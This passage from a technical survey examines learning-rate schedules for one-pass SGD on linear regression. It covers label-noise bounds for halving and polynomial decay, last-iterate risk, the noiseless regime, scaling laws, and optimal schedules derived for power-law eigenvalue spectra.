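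As with averaging, start from the shift γ_t ε_t (v_i · x_t) that the label noise causes at step t. Its mean square is γ_t² σ² λ_i, and each later step s multiplies the shift by 1 − γ_s λ_i on average. The noise in different labels is independent, so the squares add up, and the excess risk weights their sum by λ_i. The label noise along v_i therefore adds

V_i = σ² λ_i² Σ_t γ_t² Π_{s > t} (1 − γ_s λ_i)²

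to the excess risk of the last iterate, for any schedule. The formula treats the later steps as if they used the average of x xᵀ, so it leaves out sampling noise. For Gaussian features the missing terms are all positive, which makes V_i a lower bound on the true noise. It is also the right order of magnitude when the step sizes are small compared with 1/tr H.

Under a constant step size, the sum is a geometric series that settles at

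V_i = σ² γλ_i / (2 − γλ_i) ≈ σ² γλ_i / 2.

This is the constant-step noise level from earlier, weighted by λ_i, and a longer run doesn't reduce it.

With λ = 0.1, γ = 0.1 and N = 4,096, the constant schedule leaves noise of 0.0050σ². The halving schedule starts at the same step size and halves it every 342 steps, and the noise falls as follows.

| Steps completed | Step size just used | Label noise, as a multiple of σ² |
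|---|---|---|
| 342 | 0.1 | 0.0050 |
| 684 | 0.05 | 0.0026 |
| 1,026 | 0.025 | 0.0015 |
| 1,368 | 0.0125 | 0.0010 |
| 2,052 | 0.003125 | 0.00064 |
| 4,096 | 0.00005 | 0.00053 |

The final noise is about a tenth of what the constant schedule leaves, and most of the reduction happens in the first third of the run. In a phase of K steps at step size γ, the noise already present is multiplied by about exp(−2γλ_i K). While γ is well above 1/(λ_i K), each phase is long enough for the noise to settle near its new, lower level of γλ_i σ²/2. Once γ is well below 1/(λ_i K), the steps are too small to remove or add much noise, so it stays at order σ²/K.

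That level does not depend on the eigenvalue. A direction with a larger eigenvalue starts with more noise but also keeps losing it for more phases. For λ = 1 the same schedule leaves 0.00055σ², almost exactly as much as for λ = 0.1. The user doesn't need to know the eigenvalues, because the step size passes through a suitable value for each of them.

### Why polynomial decay forgets too slowly

A short calculation gives a minimum noise level for every schedule whose step sizes never increase. Each γ_t is then at least as large as the last step size γ_N, so replacing one of the two factors γ_t in V_i by γ_N can only make the sum smaller. Also, γ_t λ_i is at least half of 1 − (1 − γ_t λ_i)². After these two substitutions, neighbouring terms in the sum cancel, and what remains is

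V_i ≥ σ² (γ_N λ_i / 2) (1 − P_i²),

where P_i is the share of the initial mean error that survives the run. In a direction that SGD has learned, P_i is close to zero. The last iterate then contains at least about as much noise as a long run at the constant step size γ_N.

Under polynomial decay, γ_t = γ_0/t^p, the last step size is not very small compared with the others. For p below 1 it is at least (1 − p)T/N, and since T/N is the average step size, a schedule with p = ½ ends at no less than half its average. The noise in a learned direction is therefore at least about

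(1 − p) Tλ_i / 2 × σ²/N.

If p = ½ and Tλ_i = 100, this comes to 25σ²/N. When N = 4,096, the halving schedule leaves about 2σ²/N in each strong direction, and the factor multiplying σ²/N grows only with log N.

With polynomial decay at p = ½, the step size falls by only 29 per cent over the second half of the run, so each new step keeps adding noise at nearly the old rate, even though strong directions could lose their existing noise quickly. With p = 1, the last step size is much smaller than the average, but the sum of the step sizes grows only as the logarithm of N. At N = 4,096 the sum is about 9γ_0, so SGD learns very little beyond the strongest directions.

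The two requirements on the schedule conflict when the eigenvalues are far apart. Learning a direction with a small eigenvalue μ requires T to be at least about 1/μ, and polynomial decay then leaves noise of at least order (λ_1/μ)σ²/N in the direction with the largest eigenvalue, λ_1.

### The worst case in a finite number of dimensions

This conflict motivated the first theoretical case for halving. In *The Step Decay Schedule*, Ge, Kakade and colleagues (2019) studied the last iterate of one-pass SGD with d weights. With N examples, the best achievable excess risk is of order dσ²/N, and averaged SGD reaches it. They asked whether any schedule could reach this rate without averaging.

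Their results use the condition number κ = ρ/μ. Here μ is the smallest eigenvalue of H, and ρ is a bound on the typical squared length of the features, defined by E[‖x‖² x xᵀ] ⪯ ρH. For every κ, they construct a regression problem on which all schedules of the form c/(b + t^p), with p between ½ and 1, have an excess risk of at least

κ/32 × dσ²/N

once N is at least κ^(4/3). Tuning b and c doesn't help. Halving at regular intervals, from a starting step size of 1/(2ρ), guarantees an excess risk of at most 8 log N × dσ²/N plus a contribution from the starting point that shrinks exponentially. The loss from returning the last iterate thus falls from a factor of κ to a factor of log N. If the user also knows μ, a more elaborate schedule replaces log N by log κ.

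Ge and colleagues ran SGD for 160,000 steps on problems with two weights and κ between 50 and 400, searching thoroughly over starting step sizes and decay parameters. Even in these small problems, the final error grew in proportion to κ under polynomial decay but did not grow under step decay. They also trained a 44-layer network on CIFAR-10. Its test error was 7.6 per cent with exponential decay, the continuous version of halving, compared with 10.2 per cent with 1/t decay and 11.6 per cent with 1/√t decay. A neural network has no fixed spectrum, so this result is at most suggestive for the theory.

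Halving requires the user to fix the length of the run in advance, and this is unavoidable. Ge and colleagues construct a problem on which SGD, under any schedule with step sizes up to 1/(2ρ), keeps producing weight vectors whose excess risk exceeds dσ²/N by a factor of order κ/log κ, however long it runs. A user who stops at an arbitrary time may stop at one of them.

The network experiment showed a similar pattern. Exponential decay tuned for 33 passes over the data had a test error of 10.4 per cent after 33 passes and 8.6 per cent after 100. The version tuned for 100 passes had a test error of 14.4 per cent after 33 passes and 7.6 per cent after 100. Someone choosing between them from a 33-pass trial would have picked the one with the higher error after 100 passes.

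These guarantees depend on the total number of dimensions, d, so they are uninformative when d is larger than N. If μ can be arbitrarily small, the guarantee for step decay also multiplies the initial error by d. An overparameterised problem needs a bound that depends only on the number of directions in which noise accumulates.

### Upper and lower bounds for any spectrum

Wu and colleagues provide such a bound in *Last Iterate Risk Bounds*. Their algorithm is the halving schedule with a first phase of adjustable length. The user chooses a starting step size γ_0 and a number of extra steps s, and s determines the phase length K = (N − s)/log₂(N − s). SGD takes s + K steps at γ_0, then halves the step size every K steps until it has used all N examples.

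Setting s = 0 gives the plain halving schedule. A larger s raises the total step size, which is about γ_0(s + 2K), but shortens the later phases.

The label noise in the last iterate is of order σ²D/K, with an effective dimension D made up of three parts:

D = k* + γ_0 K Σ_{k* < i ≤ k†} λ_i + γ_0² K(s + K) Σ_{i > k†} λ_i².

Here k* is the index of the last eigenvalue that is at least 1/(γ_0 K), and k† is the index of the last eigenvalue that is at least 1/(γ_0(s + K)). Each part follows from the noise sum.

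- **Eigenvalues above 1/(γ_0 K).** The halving phases are long enough to remove noise, which freezes at about σ²/K in every direction.
- **Eigenvalues between the two thresholds.** The noise reaches its constant-step level, about γ_0 λ_i σ²/2, during the long first phase, but the later phases are too short to remove it.
- **Eigenvalues below 1/(γ_0(s + K)).** Noise has been building up for the whole run without shrinking much. It amounts to about γ_0² λ_i² σ² for each of the first s + K steps.

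For example, let λ_i = 1/i², N = 10,000, γ_0 = 0.1 and s = 5,000. Then K is about 407, k* = 6 and k† = 23. The six strongest directions add 6 to the effective dimension, the next seventeen together add 4.5, and the rest add 0.6, for a total of about 11.

When s = 0, the middle group disappears and D has the same form as for averaged SGD, with N replaced by K. Returning the last iterate instead of the average therefore requires more examples by roughly a logarithmic factor.

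Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, give a convenient version of the full bounds for s = 0 and a run that starts at zero:

E[R(w_N)] ≤ C_1 (B + (σ² + αS) D/K),

E[R(w_N)] ≥ C_2 (B + σ² D/K).

Here C_1 and C_2 are constants. The bias error of gradient descent on the expected loss is B = Σ_i λ_i P_i² (v_i · w*)². The total signal is S = ‖w*‖²_H, the excess risk of predicting zero for every example. The constant α comes from the fourth-moment assumption used in the analysis of averaging, and the term αS accounts for sampling noise. The upper bound holds for step sizes below a small multiple of 1/(α tr H), and the lower bound assumes Gaussian features.

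Wu and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in their analysis. Their upper bound on the bias error contains a logarithmic factor that their lower bound lacks. The bounds also match only if the signal-to-noise ratio S/σ² stays below a constant, since otherwise the sampling noise in the upper bound can exceed the entire lower bound. The version by Lin and colleagues removes the logarithm but keeps the condition on the signal-to-noise ratio, so the theory is least precise for problems with nearly noiseless labels.

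### The two schedules at equal total step size

A worst-case result leaves open the possibility that polynomial decay is better on most ordinary problems. Wu and colleagues rule this out by comparing the schedules on each problem separately. They give both schedules the same total step size, which makes the mean error nearly the same, so the comparison depends mainly on the error due to noise.

The noise sum shows why halving cannot do much worse than polynomial decay. If the halving schedule spends the first half of the run at γ_0 and its step sizes sum to T, then γ_0 is at most 2T/N. Later halvings only reduce the noise, so a learned direction ends with noise of at most about Tλ_i σ²/N. Polynomial decay leaves at least (1 − p)/2 times that amount.

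In directions that SGD has not learned under either schedule, the noise is roughly σ²λ_i² times the sum of the squared step sizes. That sum is at least T²/N for any schedule whose N step sizes add up to T, because equal step sizes minimise it. For the halving schedule, it is at most 2T²/N.

For any fixed p below 1, halving leaves at most a constant multiple of the label noise that polynomial decay leaves in each direction. Polynomial decay has no such bound relative to halving, because its noise keeps growing with λ_i, while halving holds the noise near σ²/K. Wu and colleagues extend the comparison to the whole excess risk and prove that, under their assumptions, halving is at most a logarithmic factor worse on any problem and far better on some.

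The next table shows the noise sum for four schedules with N = 4,096 and T = 68.4, the total step size of the earlier halving run. The last three columns give the label noise as a multiple of σ².

| Schedule | Starting step size | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.017 | 0.0084 | 0.00084 | 0.00006 |
| Polynomial, p = ½ | 0.54 | 0.0043 | 0.00046 | 0.00010 |
| Constant for 2,235 steps, then halving every 187 | 0.028 | 0.0010 | 0.00075 | 0.00010 |
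| Halving every 342 steps | 0.1 | 0.00055 | 0.00053 | 0.00020 |

All four schedules leave about half of the mean error at λ = 0.01, a thousandth of it at λ = 0.1 and essentially none at λ = 1. Polynomial decay leaves eight times as much noise as plain halving at λ = 1, slightly less at λ = 0.1 and half as much at λ = 0.01, because plain halving concentrates most of its total step size in a few hundred large steps. Lengthening the first phase of halving removes that disadvantage in the weak direction but loses some of the advantage in the strong ones.

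Halving helps more when more of the spectrum lies well above the threshold 1/T. If all the learned directions have eigenvalues close to the threshold, the schedules perform similarly. For the spectrum λ_i = 1/i², the noise in the learned directions grows as T/N under polynomial decay, but only as √T log N/N under plain halving. SGD with halving can therefore learn directions with smaller eigenvalues before noise dominates.

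Wu and colleagues also compared the schedules in simulations with 256 features. They combined two spectra with three target vectors, tuned the starting step size for each schedule and averaged 20 runs. The results agreed with their theory, but six problems with 256 features cannot test its claim about every spectrum.

### Perfect labels

If the labels contain no noise, V_i is zero and the main reason for reducing the step size disappears. Sampling noise remains, but it shrinks as the predictions improve. Varre, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021) prove in *Last iterate convergence of SGD for Least-Squares in the Interpolation regime* that the last iterate converges in this setting at a constant step size, without averaging.

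Their most general theorem needs only a finite ρ and a target vector of finite length. With γ = 1/(4ρ ln N), the excess risk after N steps is at most

6ρ‖w*‖² ln N / N.

This step size is constant within a run but depends slightly on the run's length. Varre and colleagues remove both logarithms under somewhat stronger conditions on the features and the target.

For power-law problems they obtain faster rates. In terms of the spectrum exponent a and the source exponent r, the excess risk falls essentially as N to the power −2r or −(2 − 1/a), whichever is slower. The first rate is the bias error of ordinary gradient descent. The second comes from sampling noise early in the run, when the predictions are still poor. This noise spreads into all directions, including weak ones that shed it slowly. After k more steps, what remains of it is proportional to

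Σ_i λ_i² exp(−2γλ_i k),

which falls as k^(−(2 − 1/a)).

For a = 2, SGD on the hard target (r = 1/8) has a rate of N^(−1/4), the same as gradient descent. On the easy target (r = 1), gradient descent would reach N^(−2), but sampling noise limits SGD to about N^(−1.5). This is still much faster than any rate possible with noisy labels.

Varre and colleagues simulated SGD on two problems with 300 Gaussian features and a step size of 1/(2 tr H), averaging ten runs. The results matched the predicted rates of N^(−1) and N^(−1.75). The last iterate did slightly better than the average of all iterates. On the first problem, the last iterate also switched to exponential convergence once SGD had begun to learn the weakest direction, while the average kept improving slowly. On the second problem, the switch would have taken around ten billion steps.

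They left open whether the logarithm in the general theorem was necessary. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) studied a broader class of smooth convex losses, and its guarantee weakened as the constant step size grew. For squared error with features of length at most 1, a step size of 1 gave a rate of only about 1/√N, and getting close to 1/N required a step size of order 1/log N.

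Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, have since proved a 1/N rate for noiseless squared error at every constant step size below 2 (on the same scale). The logarithm is therefore unnecessary, at least for features of bounded length. With noise, their bound for smooth convex losses has an extra term proportional to the step size times the noise variance. A longer run doesn't reduce this term, so the last iterate still needs a decaying step size when the labels are noisy.

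### A scaling law without a visible variance term

The bounds for halving also help to explain a regularity in the training of large neural networks. Researchers fit the test error of a model with M parameters, trained on N examples, by a formula of the form

constant + c_1/M^(a_1) + c_2/N^(a_2).

For language models, Lin and colleagues cite fitted exponents of about 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. Classical statistics predicts an additional variance term that grows with the number of parameters. The fitted formula has no such term, so under it a larger model is always better.

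Lin and colleagues reproduce this in linear regression. The features have infinitely many directions with eigenvalues i^(−a), but the model sees only M random combinations of them and has one weight for each. It learns by one pass of SGD with the plain halving schedule. The coefficients of the target are random, with the same variance in every direction, which places the problem on the border between easy and hard targets. With N_eff = N/log₂N and noise variance 1, the expected squared error is

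1 + Θ(M^(−(a − 1))) + Θ((γN_eff)^(−(a − 1)/a)),

where Θ means "of the order of". The first variable term is the signal that M combinations cannot represent, and the second is the signal that SGD has not yet learned.

The variance error is of order min(M, (γN_eff)^(1/a))/N_eff. It grows with M only while M is below (γN_eff)^(1/a), the number of directions that SGD has time to learn. Beyond that point, extra parameters add only directions that SGD does not have time to learn, so the implicit regularisation of a single pass keeps a larger model from overfitting.

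Lin and colleagues describe the variance as strictly higher order than the other errors. This is correct for hard targets but too strong on the border, where their formulas give a variance of about γ times the unlearned signal when M is large. At a fixed step size, the variance and the unlearned signal then shrink at the same rate. The variance changes the constant in front of the data term but not the exponent, so someone fitting the formula would still find no separate variance term.

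The simulations used a starting step size of 0.1 and averaged results over 1,000 random draws of the target and the feature combinations. They measured the data exponent against N_eff.

| Spectrum exponent | Model-size exponent, fitted | Model-size exponent, predicted | Data exponent, fitted | Data exponent, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| a = 2 | 1.07 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

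The law also implies how to divide a fixed amount of computation, M × N, between model size M and number of examples N. Up to logarithmic factors, the best model size grows as the computation to the power 1/(a + 1), and the best number of examples as the computation to the power a/(a + 1). When a = 2 and the computation increases eightfold, the best model is twice as large and is trained on four times as many examples.

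For easier targets, the user must tune the step size to keep the variance from dominating the error. When a = 2, r = 3/8 and the model is large enough not to limit the result, a fixed starting step size makes the bias error fall as N_eff^(−0.75) but the variance only as N_eff^(−0.5), so the variance dominates in a long run. Reducing the starting step size in proportion to N_eff^(−0.2) balances the two, and both then fall as N_eff^(−0.6). The optimal error again has one term for model size and one for data. The upper and lower bounds match only for r below ½, which excludes the easy target with r = 1.

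Lin and colleagues conjecture that language models follow the simple formula for the same reason, since developers usually train them on each example only once or a few times. As evidence they cite Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that the formula fails when a model is trained for up to seven passes over its data. This is consistent with the explanation, because repeated passes give SGD more time to fit noise, but the linear model covers only one pass.

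## The best schedule when eigenvalues follow a power law

When the eigenvalues follow a power law, λ_i = i^(−a), we can solve for the schedule with the lowest risk, instead of computing the risk of a given schedule as we have so far. *Eigencurve* (2021), by Pan, Ye and Zhang, was an early step. It builds a schedule from the spectrum of a finite-dimensional problem and proves that its rate is optimal up to constant factors. Li and colleagues point out that this proof verifies one prescribed schedule and doesn't minimise over all schedules. Their paper and one by Bordelon and Mori, both from February 2026, carry out the full minimisation for one-pass SGD.

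### The risk in terms of the step size still to come

Let χ(t) be the sum of the step sizes from step t to the end of the run. It starts at χ(0) = T, the total step size, and falls to zero at step N. If we treat t as continuous, the step size is γ(t) = −dχ/dt.

Label noise that enters at step t shrinks along v_i by a factor of about exp(−λ_i χ(t)) before the run ends. Adding up the noise sum from the previous section over all directions gives, for a run that starts at zero,

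R ≈ Σ_i λ_i (v_i · w*)² exp(−2λ_i T) + σ² ∫ γ(t)² g(χ(t)) dt, where g(χ) = Σ_i λ_i² exp(−2λ_i χ).

The function g measures how much of the noise from one step is left at the end, and the literature calls it the forgetting kernel. Along a single direction the noise dies away exponentially. But g adds up infinitely many directions with ever smaller eigenvalues, so it falls only as a power of χ. Directions with λ_i well above 1/χ have lost their noise. The remaining ones start at about i = χ^(1/a), and their squared eigenvalues i^(−2a) add up to order χ^(−(2−1/a)). The signal term is of order T^(−2r), as before. Up to constant factors,

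R ≈ χ(0)^(−2r) + σ² ∫ (dχ/dt)² χ^(−(2−1/a)) dt.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula of this kind for general schedules. They call it a functional scaling law because the risk depends on the whole schedule as a function, not only on a few numbers such as N. The formula also applies at intermediate steps, so it predicts the entire loss curve. In their simulations, its predictions closely matched the average of 1,000 SGD runs under a cosine schedule, a constant-then-decay schedule and a schedule that repeatedly rises and falls.

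### Deriving the best schedule

Fixing the total step size T also fixes the signal term. The problem is then to spread T over N steps so that the least noise remains.

The noise integral becomes simple if we measure the remaining step size on a different scale. Define

F(χ) = ∫ √g(z) dz, with z running from 0 to χ,

and follow u(t) = F(χ(t)). Since u changes at the rate −γ√g, the noise term is σ² times the integral of (du/dt)². Over N steps u has to fall from F(T) to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral of the squared rate is smallest when u falls at a constant rate, and the smallest value is F(T)²/N.

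At the optimum, γ(t)² g(χ(t)) is the same at every step, so each step leaves the same amount of noise in the final weights. Steps can be large early on, because most of their noise will disappear, but must be small at the end. Li and colleagues also use Cauchy–Schwarz. Bordelon and Mori derive the same condition in the form of a conservation law, the way physicists derive conservation of energy.

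For the power law, √g is proportional to χ^(−(1−1/(2a))), so F is proportional to χ^(1/(2a)). If F(χ) falls in a straight line, then

χ(t) = T (1 − t/N)^(2a), and γ(t) = (2aT/N) (1 − t/N)^(2a−1).

This is power decay with exponent 2a − 1, or 3 when a = 2. The target plays no part in the shape. It matters only for the choice of T, which has to balance

T^(−2r) + σ² T^(1/a)/N.

The best T grows as N^(a/(1+2ar)), and the excess risk falls as N^(−2ar/(1+2ar)). Classical results show that no method has a better rate on every problem with these two exponents.

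Both papers give this shape and rate. Bordelon and Mori also work out the constant:

T ≈ ½ [N Γ(2r + 1) / (aσ² Γ(2 − 1/a))]^(a/(1+2ar)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Li and colleagues write the decay as (1 + δ − t/N)^(2a−1), with a δ that vanishes as N grows. The true g stays finite when χ reaches zero, so the best last step is small but positive.

### An easy target with numbers

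For a = 2, the easy target with r = 1, σ² = 1 and N = 10,000, the closed form gives T = 20.9 and an excess risk of 0.0014. Computing g exactly gives T = 23.5 and an excess risk of 0.0009. The closed form overestimates the risk because it uses the power law to the end of the run, where the power law overstates the noise from the last steps. The exponents are reliable only for long runs, and the constants only for even longer ones.

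The next table compares this optimum with four common schedules, using the exact sums and the best starting step size for each. The exponential schedule shrinks the step size smoothly, halving it every 753 steps. The figures leave out sampling noise, which is small here.

| Schedule | Best starting step size | Unlearned signal | Label noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0015 | 0.00058 | 0.00109 | 0.0017 |
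| Exponential | 0.018 | 0.00032 | 0.00117 | 0.0015 |
| Constant, then linear decay over the last 20% | 0.0022 | 0.00032 | 0.00092 | 0.0012 |
| Linear | 0.0044 | 0.00025 | 0.00072 | 0.00098 |
| Optimal | 0.0070 | 0.00023 | 0.00067 | 0.00090 |

The optimal schedule ends at a step size of 0.00025. It nearly halves the risk of the constant schedule, but linear decay is only 8 or 9 per cent worse. Averaging at a constant step size performs about as well as the optimal schedule, with a total error of 0.00091 on the same problem.

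### Hard targets and the stability limit

The best starting step size is 2aT/N, which scales as N^(a/(1+2ar) − 1). For hard targets, where 1 + 2ar < a, it grows with the length of the run and eventually exceeds the stability limit. With a = 2 and r = 1/8, the formula gives about 18 at N = 10,000, far above the limit of 0.61 for this spectrum.

The minimisation then needs a cap on the step size. Li and colleagues show that the best step sizes never increase. If a small step comes before a large one, swapping them reduces the noise, because the noise from the large step then has longer to disappear. The best schedule is therefore a constant-then-decay schedule, which stays at the cap for a first phase and then decays with the same exponent 2a − 1.

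The length of the decay follows from another balance. Let c be the fraction of the run spent on it. Decaying reduces T by an amount proportional to c, which raises the unlearned signal by about cN^(−2r). The noise left at the end is of order (cN)^(−(1−1/a)). Setting the two equal gives

c of order N^(−(a−1−2ar)/(2a−1)).

For the hard target, the best fraction of steps to spend on the decay scales as N^(−1/6), so it falls to about a third when the run is a thousand times longer, although the number of decay steps still grows.

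Suppose the user caps the step size at 0.1. With the other settings as before, the schedules compare as follows.

| Schedule, starting at 0.1 | Unlearned signal | Label noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.472 | 0.003 | 0.475 |
| Constant | 0.271 | 0.081 | 0.352 |
| Linear | 0.322 | 0.006 | 0.328 |
| Constant, then linear decay over the last 20% | 0.278 | 0.012 | 0.290 |
| Optimal: constant, then cubic decay over the last 11% | 0.276 | 0.012 | 0.289 |

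Sampling noise is larger in this problem and would add roughly a third to the label-noise column, without changing the order of the schedules. Nearly all the error is signal that SGD has not had time to learn. Linear decay beats the constant schedule because it removes most of the noise, but it also halves the sum of the step sizes. Decaying over only the last 20 per cent of the run removes nearly as much noise and leaves less signal unlearned. The exponential schedule spends most of the run at very small step sizes, so it leaves far more signal unlearned.

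### Why no schedule does better on hard targets

Under the best schedule, SGD's excess risk for hard targets falls only as N^(−2r). For r = 1/8 this is N^(−1/4), while the best rate for any method is N^(−1/3). Halving the excess risk therefore takes 16 times as many examples with SGD and 8 times as many with an optimal method.

The total step size T limits how fast the error can fall, because stability caps T at a multiple of N. Li and colleagues prove that this cap is enough to rule out a better rate. For any schedule with bounded step sizes, they construct a problem with Gaussian features whose target lies entirely along one direction, with eigenvalue about 1/T. SGD then fails to learn a constant fraction of the target's signal, which is at least of order N^(−2r).

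Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, treat the easy and hard cases together. They minimise the functional scaling law over all schedules with a bounded peak step size and find that the best rate for one-pass SGD is the slower of N^(−2r) and N^(−2ar/(1 + 2ar)). Their result applies to this formula for the risk, whereas the lower bound by Li and colleagues applies directly to discrete SGD.

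The limit depends on the algorithm as well as the data. SignSGD uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, moving each weight by a fixed amount in the direction that reduces the loss. Wang and colleagues show that gradient noise makes it behave like SGD on a problem with eigenvalues √λ_i, which lie closer together. In their continuous-time model, signSGD therefore reaches the optimal rate of N^(−1/3) on the hard target with r = 1/8. This depends on the features lining up with the coordinate axes, and the advantage shrank in simulations when they rotated the features. Bordelon and Mori found numerically that varying the momentum over the run also improves the rate for hard targets, but they have no formula for the improved exponent. Reusing examples can also get past the one-pass limit.

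### Constant, exponential and constant-then-decay schedules

In *Functional Scaling Laws*, Li and colleagues put three schedules into their formula and tuned the step size for each, which gave the rates in the table. The easy-target entry for exponential decay comes from the noise term above, where a step size proportional to χ leaves noise of order T^(1/a) log N/N.

| Schedule | Easy targets | Hard targets |
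|---|---|---|
| Constant | N^(−2r/(1+2r)) | N^(−2r/(1+2r)) |
| Exponential | (N/log N)^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) | (N/log N)^(−2r) |
| Constant then decay | N^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) × (log N)^(2r(a−1)/(1+2ar)) | N^(−2r) |

Constant-then-decay has the fastest rate, followed by exponential decay and then the constant schedule. For the easy target, the constant schedule has a rate of N^(−0.67), and the other two have N^(−0.8) with different powers of log N. The constant schedule is slower because only a smaller step size can reduce its noise, and a smaller step size also reduces T.

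The ranking holds for long runs. In the hard example, the exponential schedule was worse than the constant one at N = 10,000, even though its rate is better.

### How fast the step size must fall at the end

Most users pick a shape, such as linear or cosine, and tune only the starting step size. Li and colleagues and Bordelon and Mori both ask how much this loses. Suppose the shape depends on the fraction of the run completed, and the step size falls as (1 − t/N)^p near the end. Then χ falls as (1 − t/N)^(p+1), and near the end the step size is

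γ = (T/N) (χ/T)^(p/(p+1)), up to a constant factor.

Substituting this into the noise term gives an integral over χ with two cases. If p is above a − 1, most of the remaining noise comes from early and middle steps and lies in directions whose eigenvalues are too small for it to decay. The noise is then of order T^(1/a)/N, as under the best schedule. If p is below a − 1, most of the remaining noise comes from the last few steps, where the learning rate is too large, and the noise is of order T^(1/(p+1))/N.

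Any shape with p above a − 1 therefore reaches the optimal rate, and using the exact exponent 2a − 1 improves only the constant. Linear decay has p = 1, so it reaches this rate when a is below 2. Near the end of cosine decay, the learning rate shrinks like the square of the remaining time, so p = 2 and the schedule reaches the optimal rate when a is below 3. When p = a − 1, the rate has an extra logarithmic factor, as with linear decay in the a = 2 example.

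When the final decay is too shallow, p + 1 replaces a in the rate for easy targets, so a faster-falling spectrum no longer helps. Li and colleagues call this schedule-induced capacity saturation. They tested it with a = 5 and r = 0.4, averaging 500 runs of SGD for each setting. Power decay with p = 4.2 matched its predicted rate of N^(−0.80), and cosine decay matched its slower predicted rate of about N^(−0.71). Saturation does not affect hard enough targets, because their unlearned signal outweighs the extra noise.

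The same analysis removes a logarithmic factor from the bound on the last iterate's excess risk. The halving schedule loses a factor of log N because each phase lasts only about N/log N steps. Power decay keeps the step size within a constant factor of its starting value for a fixed fraction of the run, and still makes the last steps small. For easy targets, Li and colleagues prove that the last iterate of ordinary, discrete SGD with power decay has an excess risk of order N^(−2ar/(1+2ar)). They say this is the first such proof for the last iterate, though averaged SGD was already known to reach the rate. For hard targets they prove a rate of N^(−2r), provided p is above 2r/(1 − 2r), which is 1/3 when r = 1/8.

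### The length of the final decay

Colomban and colleagues study schedules that decay the step size linearly over the last fraction c of the run. The risk has an exact formula in their single-eigenvector model, so they can compare decaying over the last fifth of the run with decaying over all of it. Formulas that hold only up to constants cannot show which is better.

The exponent is the same for any fixed c above zero, so even a short decay beats the constant schedule by a power of N. The constant factor is smallest at c = 1, which is linear decay from the start. With r = 1 and a above 2, decaying over the last 20 per cent of the run gives 1.5 times the risk of full linear decay in the limit of long runs. With a = 1.5, the ratio is about 1.3.

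This differs from the late decay that is best for hard targets because Colomban and colleagues make different assumptions. They assume that the squared weights of the initial error shrink from one direction to the next. This makes 1 + 2ar larger than a, so every target they analyse is easy. They also study only linear decays. For a above 2, they find the slower rate that Li and colleagues predict for p = 1, and they say that linear decay is no longer optimal among all schedules.

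Their comparison retunes the starting step size for every c. This is essential because changing the decay length without retuning can easily lead to the wrong conclusion about which length is better. A run with a short decay has a larger total step size and less time to reduce noise, so its best starting step size is smaller. In the easy example above, the best starting step size for linear decay is 0.0044, twice the best value for a 20 per cent decay. Colomban and colleagues show that this ratio doesn't depend on the length of the run. They cite an experiment by Schaipp and colleagues on Llama-style language models that also found a ratio of about 2.

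The exact results have two practical limits. The risk can take more than 100,000 steps to approach its limiting formula, especially when a is near 2. The single-eigenvector model also differs from Gaussian features at large step sizes. Colomban and colleagues find numerically that the two models agree as the step size goes to zero, and the best step size for easy targets does go to zero.

### When the run length is unknown

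All the schedules that reach the optimal rate depend on t/N, so the user has to know N in advance. Li and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for the last iterate if the step sizes never increase. They consider a schedule whose shape depends only on t, such as 1/√t, and let the user retune its overall scale for each N. Under mild conditions on the shape, the exponent that holds across all run lengths is no better than 2r/(1 + 2r), the exponent of the constant schedule.

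Polynomial decay shows why, because it leaves noise of at least order T/N in the last iterate, as the previous section showed. The risk is then at least of order T^(−2r) + T/N, and the best choice of T gives the constant schedule's rate. If a profile fell fast enough to avoid this noise at every run length, its total step size would barely grow. Bordelon and Mori reach the same exponent for step sizes proportional to a power of t when the scale may also depend on N.

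Colomban and colleagues cite 2026 work by Meterez and colleagues in which averaged SGD reaches the optimal rates for least squares even when N is not known in advance. A rough calculation shows how. If the step size falls as t^(−(1 − a/(1+2ar))), which is t^(−0.6) for the easy target, the total step size T after t steps is of order t^(a/(1+2ar)), the best value for a run of that length. Averaging reduces the noise in each learned direction to about σ²/t, whatever the step size, and SGD has learned about T^(1/a) directions. The total noise is therefore of order T^(1/a)/t at every t, the same as under the best schedule for a run of t steps.

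The user still has to choose how fast the step size falls, and the best choice depends on a and r. When the target is easy, a constant step size with averaging must be set differently for each run length. Colomban and colleagues find that, with the right value, it matches the rate of constant-then-decay when a is below 2 and r is below 1.

### Larger batches in place of smaller steps

Larger mini-batches also reduce the noise in each step. Bordelon and Mori jointly minimise the risk over step size and batch size for a fixed total number of examples. Many combinations reach the same risk. The one with the fewest steps keeps the step size at its maximum and increases the batch size as (1 − t/N)^(−(1−1/(2a))), where N is now the number of steps.

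For easy targets, this shortens training considerably if the examples in a batch can be processed in parallel. The number of steps grows only as the number of examples to the power a/(1 + 2ar), which is 0.4 for the easy target. Wang and colleagues find the same exponent by working out how large a fixed batch can be without increasing the risk. For hard targets, neither method helps by more than a constant factor, because plain SGD already takes the largest stable steps for most of the run.

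### Schedule searches and neural networks

*What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* searches directly for good schedules, which tests whether shape matters as little as the theory suggests. It separates the shape of a schedule from its base step size and tries 16 base step sizes for every shape. The search took more than ten million training runs on the image task CIFAR-10 and more than a million on the text task WikiText-103. The main result is that the base step size matters far more than the family of shapes, unless the schedule is constant. This fits the linear theory, in which the constant schedule has a worse exponent and schedules with a fast enough final decay differ only by a constant factor.

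On the linear regression task, a formula for the loss allows the optimal schedule to be computed numerically and compared with the results of random search. The best schedules found by random search shared some features with this optimum but performed slightly worse. The optimum had no warm-up and a sharp decay, whereas warm-up and a gradual decay worked best on the two neural-network tasks. The schedule derived for power-law eigenvalues has no warm-up, since its step sizes never increase.

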